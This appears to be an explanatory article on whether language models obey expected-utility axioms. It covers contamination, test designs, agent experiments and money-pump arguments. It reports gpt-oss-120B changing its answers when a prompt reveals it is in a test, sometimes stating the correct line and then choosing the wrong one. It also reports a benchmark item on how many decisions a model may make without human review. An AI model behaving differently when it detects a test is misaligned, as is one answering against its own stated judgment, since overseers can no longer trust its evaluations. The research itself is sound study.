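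Even a perfect score on this kind of test would not show that a model obeys the independence axiom. It would show only that some stable ranking of bundles could explain the purchases, and that ranking need not follow expected utility. Suppose each of two assets pays out in one of two equally likely events. Someone could value every bundle at 0.42 times its higher payout plus 0.58 times its lower one, and always buy the best bundle they can afford. Their purchases would never conflict, but they would be treating a 50% chance of the higher payout as if it were 42%. Prospect theory uses distorted weights of this kind to explain the Allais pattern.

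### A test with the necessary controls

For the common-ratio problem, a researcher could write ten paraphrases and use each one for both pairs, so that the format stays the same. Each paraphrase would appear with the options in both orders and the labels both ways round. Running each version 20 times, each time in a new conversation, would give 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 20 = 1,600 answers. The researcher should calculate the margin of error from the variation between paraphrases, because treating all 1,600 answers as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

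The researcher should add a few dominance checks, in which one option pays more in every case. If the model fails these, it may have misread the gambles, and its other answers are poor evidence about its preferences. Passing them is not enough, because models whose risk attitudes changed with the phrasing also passed.

The last step is to compare two models of the same answers. In the first, the chance of choosing the safer option is a logistic function of expected utility, with extra terms for the options' position and label. The second adds a parameter that distorts the probabilities. The researcher fits both models to the answers for some of the paraphrases and compares how well they predict the answers for the rest. If the second model predicts no better, the researcher has no reason to claim a violation based on these answers.

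The two models are hard to tell apart with only one pair of problems, so the researcher should raise the larger prize in steps, as in the earlier design with two series of choices. Logistic noise makes the choice rate change more gradually in the series without a sure amount, but it does not change the prize at which the rate passes 50%. Varying the prizes also makes the amounts differ from the published ones, which a language model may have seen in training.

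## Could models be repeating the published experiments?

The Allais and Ellsberg problems appear in textbooks, encyclopaedias and many research papers, usually alongside the answers most people give and the answers that expected utility theory approves. A language model's training text very probably includes all of this. Researchers use the term contamination when training text includes a test or discussion of it. Contamination raises exam scores because the text contains the right answer, but on these problems it can push a model either way. A model may be repeating participants' answers when it makes the usual human choices, or the published solution when it chooses consistently, so both results are equally doubtful. For example, Bini and colleagues found that four large models chose the urn with known odds in every run, but the usual answer to that question had been in print for decades.

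A model could answer by recall, by imitation or by applying a rule. If it recalls the item, it repeats an answer it has read with that wording. It should then keep that answer when the numbers change in a way that ought to reverse it, but stop giving it when the same problem appears in an unfamiliar setting. If the model imitates a typical participant, it should show the human pattern on unfamiliar problems too, and its choices should shift with the numbers as people's do. If it applies a rule from its training, such as choosing the highest expected value, its answers should follow the numbers in any setting, whatever people usually choose. A model that learnt the rule from a textbook could still satisfy Savage's postulates, because they concern only the pattern of choices.

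### How much do models remember?

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality and values. When asked to fill in the key word missing from each item, the models succeeded 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time. When asked to choose answers that would produce a given score, GPT-5 missed by 0.1 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

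Han and colleagues count both results as contamination, but the second is weaker evidence. Anyone who reads "I see myself as someone who is reserved" can tell which answer makes a person look outgoing, even without having seen the questionnaire. The first result lacks a clean comparison because nobody has a similar model known not to have been trained on the items.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers gave a model the reference for a study and its main claim, but no data, and asked for the size of the effect. They flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the model's answer was very close to the published figure. For the common-ratio problem, a researcher could ask a model what share of people chose each option in the 1979 experiment. A model that gives the published figures was trained on text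 about the experiment, though that training may not affect its own choices.

Searching the web for copies of a test misses much of the memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that, for science and mathematics questions in a popular benchmark, signs of memorisation in the models' behaviour exceeded what web searches could find by about 38 percentage points. It also distinguishes word-for-word recall, which a paraphrase defeats, from knowledge spread over many texts, which only new material can expose. The Allais paradox is a clear case of the second kind, since so many authors have retold it. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) changed a name in a well-known question, but this catches only the simplest kind of recall.

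### Answers that follow familiar wording

Some models respond to familiar wording more than to meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few letters or words in each of 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies. On a scale where negative ratings mean immoral, people gave −2.9 to someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" and 0.5 to someone who did it "to shave him". GPT-4o-mini gave −3.9 and −3.8. This is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may handle such changes better.

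*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after several actors all give the same wrong answer. Bose told the models the name of the experiment and gave them an agreeable personality. Llama 3.3 70B followed the wrong majority 46% of the time with the original lines, but only 4% of the time when strings of invented symbols replaced them. Recall of the specific experiment would produce a drop like this. Recall does not explain the behaviour of gpt-oss-120B, whose rate fell only from 97% to 86%.

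Even an effect on newly written problems could come from a model recognising a published one. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3's choices in classic problems depended on whether the wording described gains or losses. Chandramouli and Gernand found large effects of the same kind in six newer models, using scenarios about a reserve fund, a storm, a wildfire and a disease outbreak. But every scenario has 600 units at risk and a safe option that keeps 200, as in the famous original problem.

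They also cite a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues. OpenAI's models began to make errors on the study's trick questions as they grew, but its later chat models mostly avoided them. The questions were new, which rules out word-for-word recall, but the mathematical ones followed only three templates. On one of these, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after it saw two solved examples. A model can therefore do well on new questions because it has learnt to solve questions of that type.

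### The St. Petersburg game

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, changed the structure of the St. Petersburg game rather than its wording. In this game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, and it doubles with each additional toss. Heads first comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays $2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play.

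Huang and colleagues asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the game. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models named a finite amount, and the median was $10, which resembles a human answer. The researchers then capped the game at 20 tosses, with a prize of $2²⁰, about $1 million, if none landed heads. This version has an expected value of 20 × $1 + $1 = $21. They classed 26 of the 28 models as following the expected value, which normally meant bidding exactly $21.

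Paying $10 for the original game and $21 for the shortened one is incoherent. The original pays at least as much however the coin lands, and more if the first 20 tosses are all tails. By dominance, anyone who likes money should value the original at least as highly as the shortened game, whatever their attitude to risk. Since the median was $10, at least 13 models offered $10 or less for the original, so at least 13 + 26 − 28 = 11 models must have valued the shortened game more highly.

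Doubts about payment do not explain this, because a model that bids $10 on the assumption that nobody could pay out more than about $500 should also bid about $10 for the shortened game. The models more likely had a usable rule for the shortened game but not for the original. The expected value is $21 for the shortened game but infinite for the original, and a model without a usable figure may instead give the kind of answer it has read. When Huang and colleagues told the models to calculate the expected value before bidding, 23 of the 28 still made finite bids on the original game.

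Imitation explains these results poorly. Across four variants of the game, which also changed the player's wealth, occupation and number of plays, only 13 of 112 response patterns resembled the human pattern at a temperature of zero. Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" raised the number to 27. However, Huang and colleagues based the human pattern on earlier research and did not give people the same prompts. They also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models.

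### How well do models imitate participants?

Language models often make people seem too rational when imitating them. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. The correlation between people's choices and the option with the higher expected value was 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value but only 0.61 with people's choices. Its answers were much the same when it was told to make the choices as a participant. A model's consistent choices may therefore come from inaccurate imitation of people.

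The digital twins showed a stronger Allais pattern than real people, which seems to contradict this. Both results could be true if models had learned the famous finding but were poor at predicting how people gamble in general. However, the results come from different models and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Human-like answers to a new problem do not rule out imitation either. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 2.9 million answers from participants in 210 experiments. For studies outside the training set, the best model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 26% better than they did before this training. Models without such training can also predict results they have not read. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues,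 2026) cites a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, and only one of those studies used new scenarios. In that study, GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for experiments that were not public when its training data ended.

### Recognising the test

A model may also change its behaviour because the prompt reveals that it is in an experiment. Bose ran every experiment with and without the experiment's name in the prompt. With no personality assigned, gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt announced a replication of Asch's study. In some of these answers, it stated the correct line and then chose the wrong one. Naming the experiment hardly changed the two Llama models' answers.

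Naming the experiment also created a framing effect in gpt-oss-120B. The gap between its answers to the gain and loss wordings rose from 2 to 62 percentage points on the classic disease problem, and from 2 to 79 points on an invented one. If the model were recalling the published figures, the gap should have been larger on the classic problem. Bose suggests that the model may have learnt how framing experiments generally turn out, or may respond differently when the prompt indicates a test. The name could also act as an instruction to produce the effect. Bose used only one classic and one invented scenario, so the difference between 62 and 79 may not hold for others.

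Bose did not test the Allais or Ellsberg problems. Their numbers alone may identify them to a model as well as a name would, because few other questions mention an 89% chance of $1 million.

### A design that separates the explanations

The common-ratio problem offers a choice between A, a sure $3,000, and B, an 80% chance of $4,000, and another between C, a 25% chance of $3,000, and D, a 20% chance of $4,000. A researcher could run it with the published numbers and then make two changes separately. Cutting the larger prize to $3,100 in both pairs gives A and C the higher expected values, instead of B and D. The second change is to raise the chance in D to 25% while keeping the prize at $4,000. The textbook lesson is that anyone who takes A should also take C, but after this change everyone should take D, because it offers the same chance as C of a larger prize.

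| What produces the answers | Published numbers | Larger prize cut to $3,100 | Chance in D raised to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the usual human answers | A, D | A, D | A, D |
| Recall of the lesson that A goes with C | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| Imitation of a typical participant | A, D | A, C | A, D |
| Expected value | B, D | A, C | B, D |
| Expected utility, cautious | A, C | A, C | A, D |

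The imitation row uses Tversky and Kahneman's typical parameters, and the last row describes someone who would give up the sure $3,000 only for a prize above $4,000. Each row is different, so the three versions together can distinguish explanations that predict the same answers to the published problem.

The researcher should then repeat all three versions with new amounts and in new settings, such as a courier firm choosing between bonus schemes. Recall should affect answers only to the famous wording, while imitation and rules should also affect answers to the new problems. If a model chooses A and D on the published problem but B and D on the new ones, it was probably repeating the usual human answers. If it chooses A and C on the published problem but A and D on the new ones, its familiarity with the solution was hiding a violation of independence.

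Comparing the famous setting with one new setting is not enough to tell whether a model is repeating the published experiments. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) described seven economic tasks, including a choice between lotteries, in many ways without changing the payoffs. They fitted a simple model of behaviour to the choices made under some descriptions and used it to predict choices under another. It often predicted worse than a model fitted to the new description, although the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more stable than the others. A difference between a model's choices in the famous setting and in a single new one could therefore be ordinary prompt sensitivity. With twenty new settings, a researcher can check whether the result in the famous one falls outside their range.

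The prompt could also name the Allais paradox in half of the runs and, as Bose proposes, the wrong experiment in some. If the Allais pattern appears on new problems only when the prompt names the paradox, the model is probably repeating the published result. If the pattern also appears when the paradox isn't named, the model either has its own preference for certainty or imitates people by default. Those two explanations predict the same choices in every version of the problem, so this design cannot separate them.

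### When the training data are secret

Hullman and colleagues point out that the companies behind the largest models usually publish only the training data's cutoff date. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that a problem is new to a model, and even a problem written after that date may resemble thousands of practice problems. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) raises the possibility that companies also train closed models to give the desired answers on particular questionnaires. If the training set is open, a researcher could search it for discussions of the paradox and, for a small model, train a second copy without them. Comparing the two copies' answers would show how much those texts contributed.

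Random sampling can still measure a closed model's behaviour. Hullman and colleagues describe this approach for estimating how well a model predicts people, and it works equally well for counting violations. The researcher defines a complete set of problems, such as all 6,000 combinations of 20 prizes, 10 probabilities and 30 settings. Testing the model on a random 300 of them gives an estimate, with a margin of error, of how often it violates independence across the whole set. The estimate is valid even if the model has memorised some of the problems, but it does not explain the violations or extend to problems outside the set.

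## Do choices between described gambles predict what an agent does?

In almost every experiment so far, the prompt described a gamble and the model picked an option. Agents seldom face uncertainty in that form. A coding agent, for example, judges a fix's chance of working from how earlier fixes turned out, rather than being told it is 80%. It can also run a test before committing itself, and each step affects its later choices. Results from described lotteries, whether or not they show an Allais pattern, therefore matter for agents only if they carry over to this kind of work.

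### Described odds and past results

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, looked for a similar gap in 20 models and 360 people. They used three pairs of gambles, each presented once as gains and once as losses: a 33% chance of 100 against a 34% chance of 96, an 80% chance of 5,000 against a certain 3,500, and a 10% chance of 7 against a 20% chance of 4. The prompt either stated these figures or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option, leaving the model to work out the odds.

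Ge and colleagues compared the answers with those of a chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. The models fell into two groups. The table shows the results for the leading commercial models.

| | Reasoning models | Conversational models |
|---|---|---|
| Members | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Correlation with the expected-payoff chooser | 0.86 to 1 | Below 0.5 |
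| Effect of the order of options | Almost none | Strong |
| Effect of gain or loss wording | Small | Strong, and larger than in people |
| Effect of a request to explain the choice | Small, except in Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strong |
| Effect of past payoffs instead of stated odds | Moderate | Large |

People's choices correlated at only 0.14 with those of the expected-payoff chooser, partly because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it. Neither group of models closely resembled people. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices towards the expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical one often moved conversational models part of the way back. Comparisons between versions of the same open-weight models suggest that the two groups differ because of training in mathematical reasoning. This fits Tak and colleagues' finding that models obey the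 axioms more often when they reason first.

The other reasoning models were steady, but nearly all the open-weight models, including the reasoning versions, followed expected payoff much less closely when they saw past payoffs instead of stated odds. Choosing well between described gambles is therefore weak evidence about how an open-weight model will act on a log of past results.

A model can choose differently in the two forms without making a mistake. The options in the 33% and 34% pair differ by only 0.36 in expected payoff, while the average of 20 draws typically differs from the true expected payoff by about 10. A model that relies on the listed results could therefore reasonably prefer either option. The study also leaves open whether Allais violations persist when the form changes, because no pair corresponds to options A and B in Allais's problem, although the 33% and 34% chances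 resemble C and D.

Reading a list of payoffs also differs from learning by acting, because an agent that acts sees results only for the options it tries. If it drops a tool after two failures, it never finds out whether it was just unlucky. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Horowitz and Plonsky in which models chose repeatedly. The study reported that the models had human-like biases but learned differently from people.

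### Preferences that do not work as incentives

A model can have very orderly preferences between outcomes without working harder for the ones it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. They fitted a utility scale to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest. Mean accuracy was 0.944, and the lowest accuracy for any combination of model and outcome type was 0.889.

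The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own scale in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of pieces without seeing the promised outcomes.

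| Pieces whose success rate is shown | Compared with | Share of wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of a preferred outcome | Promise of a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Promise of a harmful outcome | No promise | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea for effort improved the work in 25 of them, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement.

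Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by Δp and has a cost of c. An expected-utility maximiser makes the effort when

Δp · (u(win) − u(lose)) > c.

An agent should therefore try harder for an outcome that it values more. If effort has no downside, it should do its best for any outcome that it values at all. The models did neither. They may have treated the promise as fiction, but they did not simply ignore it, because the harmful outcomes affected their work.

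Preferences may still predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. If attitudes to risk work the same way, an Allais pattern could affect which investment an agent recommends without affecting how well it performs tasks.

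### Stated beliefs and actual decisions

Expected utility also depends on probabilities, and a model may not act on the ones it reports. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients in four medical settings. Each model stated the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

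Suppose a model puts 100 patients at 30% and diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 30% sums up everything it knows about them, illness should be no more common among those 40 than among the other 60. In symbols,

P(ill | stated probability, decision) = P(ill | stated probability).

If illness is more common among the 40, the model's decisions drew on information that its stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and medical setting failed this test, though the failures were small for the strongest models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, compared with about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

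Yamin and colleagues prove that risk attitudes alone cannot explain such a mismatch. A cautious model may act at 30% where a bold one waits for 60%, and a model that follows prospect theory may distort the 30% before using it, but each still treats any two patients at 30% the same way, apart from random variation unrelated to the illness. The proof assumes that a patient's details affect the decision only through the probability. A model that is quicker to diagnose children because it considers a missed illness worse in a child breaks this assumption. Rounding can also cause a small mismatch, if a model reports 30% for patients it puts at 27% and at 33%.

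Another test in the same paper is closer to the sure-thing principle. The probability of illness before learning a fact z should be a weighted average of the probabilities after learning it:

P(ill) = P(ill | z) · P(z) + P(ill | not z) · P(not z).

The models' answers usually departed from this rule by more than the answers of a simple statistical model fitted to the data. Large departures could produce a disjunction effect. Suppose a model puts the chance of illness at 40% for a smoker and 35% for a non-smoker, but at 20% when the record does not mention smoking. If it treats anyone whose chance is above 30%, it will treat the patient when smoking status is known, whichever it is, but not when it is unknown. Its preferences are ordinary, and the violation comes from its probabilities. This kind of violation happens only when the estimate for the unknown case falls outside the range of the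 other two.

### A benchmark with more realistic settings

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, which showed that a GPU cost made Claude Opus 5 more cautious, also tested whether answers to simple gambles predict answers elsewhere. In the basic question, the model chooses between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers recorded the sure amount at which the model switched from one option to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 switched at almost the same point however the question was worded. Claude Opus 5 was the least consistent of the four, and its switching point moved by about one token when the options changed places and by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts.

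Even the steady models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept a sure amount about 8% below the average. For Claude Sonnet 5, this discount rose from about 10% to 24%. Expected utility theory allows this change, but a trial with small sums may therefore not predict what an agent will do with large ones.

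The benchmark also includes thirteen realistic scenarios, such as running a pension fund or choosing a crop. Most models stayed close to expected value in nearly all of them, while Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one scenario, the model chooses how many of 100 decisions it may make without human review, either a fixed number or a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averages 45 and preferred it to a fixed 34. Opus 5 preferred a fixed 14 to the gamble and explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. That choice can be consistent with expected utility, because an agent's utility need not be proportional to the number of decisions it makes without review.

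The benchmark's designers note that it mostly presents a plain choice between A and B, and that it does not separate dislike of risk from a declining value of extra money or tokens. They also note that it uses only even odds, where distorted probabilities look the same as a utility that flattens as the prize grows, so it cannot detect an Allais pattern. They warn that answers to lotteries may not predict behaviour when a model acts as an agent, and they leave that question to future research.

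### Looking up facts that cannot matter

Unlike someone who must answer a question about a gamble, an agent can often find out more before it chooses. The value of learning an uncertain fact is

V = Σ P(e) · max EU(a | e) − max Σ P(e) · EU(a | e),

where e is a possible answer and each maximum is over the available actions a. This is the expected utility of choosing after learning the fact, minus that of choosing now. If the same action is best whatever the answer, V is zero, and an agent that pays to learn the fact wastes its money. Many of the students in the Hawaii problem did this. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, used this kind of calculation to help agents decide when a question is worth a user's time.

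Without such help, agents seem poor at telling which facts matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles. A simulated operator knew facts that were missing from the request and the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan. Others, called twins, sounded just as important but did not change it. In one task, the best plan changed if vehicle 1 had to return by 10:00, but not if vehicle 2 had to return by 10:40.

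The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. Their first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. Asking about a twin does not violate the sure-thing principle, because questions were free and an agent may not recognise a twin until it has compared the plans. But the small difference between the rates for twins and for facts that mattered suggests that the models seldom compared the plans before asking.

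*When to Stop Asking* (2026) found a related weakness in how models judge medical cases. A case with missing facts is still settled if those facts could not change the conclusion. Adding one relevant fact made models more likely to call a case settled even when it was not, and more reasoning did not remove the effect. The models seemed to rely partly on how much information they had, and not only on whether the missing facts could change the conclusion.

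*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested agents that can read records before travelling back in time to change an event. In one story, a dance troupe forgets its dragon head 7 times in 10, and the agent can load the head onto the van. Loading it is best whether or not the troupe would have remembered, so the agent does not need to see a later photo that shows whether the head was left behind.

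Zhang wrote 30 stories with a record of this kind. When reading had no side effects, Claude Haiku 5.5 read the record in 43% of runs, GPT-6 Luna in 48% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 41%. The record was useful in eight of the stories, or 27% of runs, so these models read it in roughly 20% to 30% of the runs where it could not help. They acted almost perfectly whether or not they read it. In most of the runs where the record was irrelevant, they therefore left it unread and still took the action that was best whatever the record contained, as the sure-thing principle requires. These were easy cases, with a stated goal and an action that could do no harm.

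Zhang then changed the rule so that whatever an agent has read stays true. An agent that sees the dragon head left behind can no longer load it, so looking at the photo lowers its chance of success from 100% to 30%. Sonnet 5.5 still read the harmful record in 56% of runs, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Haiku 5.5 in 28%, but DeepSeek Flash in only 4%. Haiku and Sonnet mostly described the record as a way to find out which change they needed. Adding a short reminder under every record that reading it could make some changes impossible cut the three higher rates to between 1% and 6%. This suggests that the models overlooked the harm, rather than wanting the information enough to accept a lower chance of success.

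Zhang also cites an October 2026 paper by Lee and colleagues, *Not all information is worth asking for*, which found that language models pay for checks that cannot change their decision. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash seldom made this mistake in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it meant paying to learn the other player's move.

### A sure-thing test for an agent

These experiments do not compare what an agent does when it knows a fact is true, when it knows the fact is false, and when it does not know which. No known published test of a tool-using agent includes all three conditions, although such a test would be easy to run.

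Suppose an agent looks after an online shop and must decide tonight whether to move it to a larger server, which costs 20 credits. The owner has applied to advertise on a popular website, which has already accepted or refused. If it accepted, moving is worth 50 credits because the shop needs the larger server to handle extra visitors. If it refused, moving is worth 40 because the owner will use the quiet week to import a large catalogue, which also requires the larger server. The agent opens a status file, and only its contents differ between conditions.

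| Condition | Status file | Net gain from moving |
|---|---|---|
| Fact known true | The website accepted | 30 |
| Fact known false | The website refused | 20 |
| Fact unknown | The result arrives tomorrow | 25 on average, at even odds |

The agent gains nothing by staying on the old server in any condition. It has a different reason to move in each known case, which Tversky and Shafir thought caused the disjunction effect. The website has already decided, so the agent's action cannot change that decision.

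The researcher should count actual moves rather than stated intentions. If the agent moves the shop in 95% of runs after an acceptance and 90% after a refusal, the sure-thing principle implies that it should move in at least 95% + 90% − 100% = 85% of runs when the answer is unknown. A rate of 60% would be a clear violation. With 200 runs in each condition, the standard error of that 25-point shortfall is about 4 points.

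In another version, the agent can pay 5 credits to see the result tonight. Seeing it is useful only if the agent would act differently after an acceptance than after a refusal. With the rates above, a mixture of consistent ways of acting can include at most 5% + 10% = 15% in which the action depends on the result. If the agent pays in more than 15% of runs, it is sometimes paying for information that would not change its action. Nothing else in the task should depend on the result, or the agent could have another reason to look.

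The test also needs a case in which the agent should pay, because an agent that never pays may be ignoring the tool. Suppose the owner has no catalogue to import, so that moving gains 30 credits after an acceptance but loses 20 after a refusal. Moving without knowing the result is worth 5 credits on average, while waiting for the result and moving only after an acceptance is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15. Learning the result is therefore worth 10 credits, and the agent should pay the fee.

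In some runs, the status file should contain an unrelated message, because any added text can change what a model does. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), researchers added either repeated evidence or irrelevant text to medical cases. The models' next responses differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, although neither addition contained new diagnostic information.

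If the prompt lists all the gains, a strong model only has to compare a few numbers, so passing the test shows little more than that it can do arithmetic. The agent should have to find the gains in the shop's files. Instead of stated odds, those files could also contain the results of the owner's last 20 applications, so that the agent has to estimate the chance of acceptance from them.

The planning tasks of Tang and colleagues could supply harder versions. For each twin, a computer solver has identified a plan that is best whether or not the twin holds. A researcher could give the agent all the other facts, then tell it that the twin holds, tell it that the twin does not hold, or leave the question open. An agent would show the disjunction effect in its work if it found the best plan in both known cases but a worse one when the question was open.

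## Can an agent that violates the principle be made to lose for certain?

An agent that fails the server test has chosen inconsistently, but it has not obviously lost anything. Some philosophers and economists argue that a trader could exploit inconsistency with a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells the earliest example, in which a dean offers a new professor three contracts. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each preferred contract offers a higher rank for only slightly less salary, but prefers C to A because C pays much more. Starting with A, the professor pays $20 for each of three swaps, A for C, C for B and B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

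The Allais choices contain no cycle like this, so a pump against them has to use a draw that takes place in stages.

### Swapping there and back

Suppose an agent makes the usual choices in Allais's problem. It holds a promise of $1 million if a number drawn from 1 to 100 is 11 or lower. For $1, a trader offers to replace this with a promise of $5 million if the number is from 2 to 11. The agent prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, so it pays.

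The trader then reveals only whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is higher, the agent gets nothing. If it is 11 or lower, the agent has a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and the trader offers to swap that for a certain $1 million, again charging $1. The agent prefers the certain amount, so it pays.

| Number drawn | Original holding | After the trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | $1,000,000 | $999,998 |
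| 12 to 100 | $0 | −$1 |

Whatever the number, the agent has paid for something it already had. This result depends on four assumptions. The agent must treat the two-stage draw like a single one, so that an 11% chance followed by a 10/11 chance counts as a 10% chance. Each preference must be strong enough to outweigh a $1 fee. When the agent considers the swap back, it must choose as it would if there had been no earlier risk. And when it accepts the original swap, it must ignore the offer that will follow.

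The agent must also prefer a certain $1 million to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Gustafsson points out that the Allais choices do not imply this preference. In Allais's problem, the agent turned down a different gamble, which also included an 89% chance of $1 million. The common-ratio version does not require this extra assumption, because one of its two choices is already between the certain amount and the gamble that replaces it.

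### Choosers who look ahead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, described a common-ratio money pump in his essay *The Allais Paradox*. A player has a 34% chance of reaching a final stage, where a switch determines whether the prize is $24,000 for certain or a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000. The player pays a penny beforehand to set the switch to the gamble, and another penny to set it back on reaching the final stage. One reader replied that he would leave the switch alone, since he knew he would later pay to reverse it.

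Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and picks the best option given those predictions. It sees that accepting the $1 swap would eventually leave it with its original holding minus the fees, so it refuses.

Gustafsson accepts that an agent with foresight can avoid the simple pump. He holds that a pump shows preferences to be irrational only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, so he describes other pumps that work on an agent that looks ahead. Suppose the agent starts with the 10% chance of $5 million, and the trader announces that if the number is 11 or lower, the agent may swap its gamble for a certain $1 million at no charge. The agent knows that it would accept, which would turn its gamble into an 11% chance of $1 million. It likes that less, so it pays $1 now to have the offer withdrawn. It could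 have kept its original gamble for free by refusing both the paid withdrawal and the swap.

Another of Gustafsson's money pumps requires only that the agent make the Allais choices. A fair coin decides which of two gambles the agent holds, and after seeing how the coin lands, the agent may pay $2 to swap the gamble.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Holding before the swap | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million |
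| Holding after the swap | 10% chance of $5 million | $1 million for certain |

An agent with the Allais pattern will swap in both cases. But before the coin lands, both rows offer the same overall chances: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. The swaps would therefore cost $2 without improving its chances. An agent that foresees this will pay $1 beforehand to cancel them, leaving it with its starting gamble minus $1.

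The same design works on Ellsberg's urn. The agent starts with a bet on black if the coin lands heads and a bet on red or yellow if it lands tails. The usual Ellsberg chooser will pay to swap the bet on black for one on red after heads, and the bet on red or yellow for one on black or yellow after tails. Before the coin lands, the chance of winning $100 is 50% with or without the swaps, whatever the colour of the ball.

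The coin pump also assumes that the agent would rather lose $1 than $2 when its chances of each prize are the same, which few people would dispute. People disagree instead about whether an agent that has survived a risk should choose as if the risk had never existed.

### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued for resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even if it would otherwise prefer to deviate. In the swap-back pump, a resolute agent pays $1 for the 10% chance of $5 million and then declines the certain $1 million, so it has paid only once and keeps the gamble it wanted. When the trader announces the free swap, the agent plans to refuse it and pays nothing.

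Gustafsson objects that keeping to the plan is hard to justify at the moment of choice. If the agent now prefers the certain $1 million, all things considered, keeping to the plan means acting against that preference. If adopting the plan changes the preference, the agent avoids the sure loss by giving up the preferences that the argument criticizes, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If the plan makes deviation impossible, the agent has used an option that the original problem did not include, and the trader could charge for it.

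In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina argues that a risk an agent has borne can affect what it should prefer afterwards, even if the bad outcome did not happen. An agent that ran an 89% risk of nothing for a chance at $5 million may therefore still want that chance when the trader offers $1 million.

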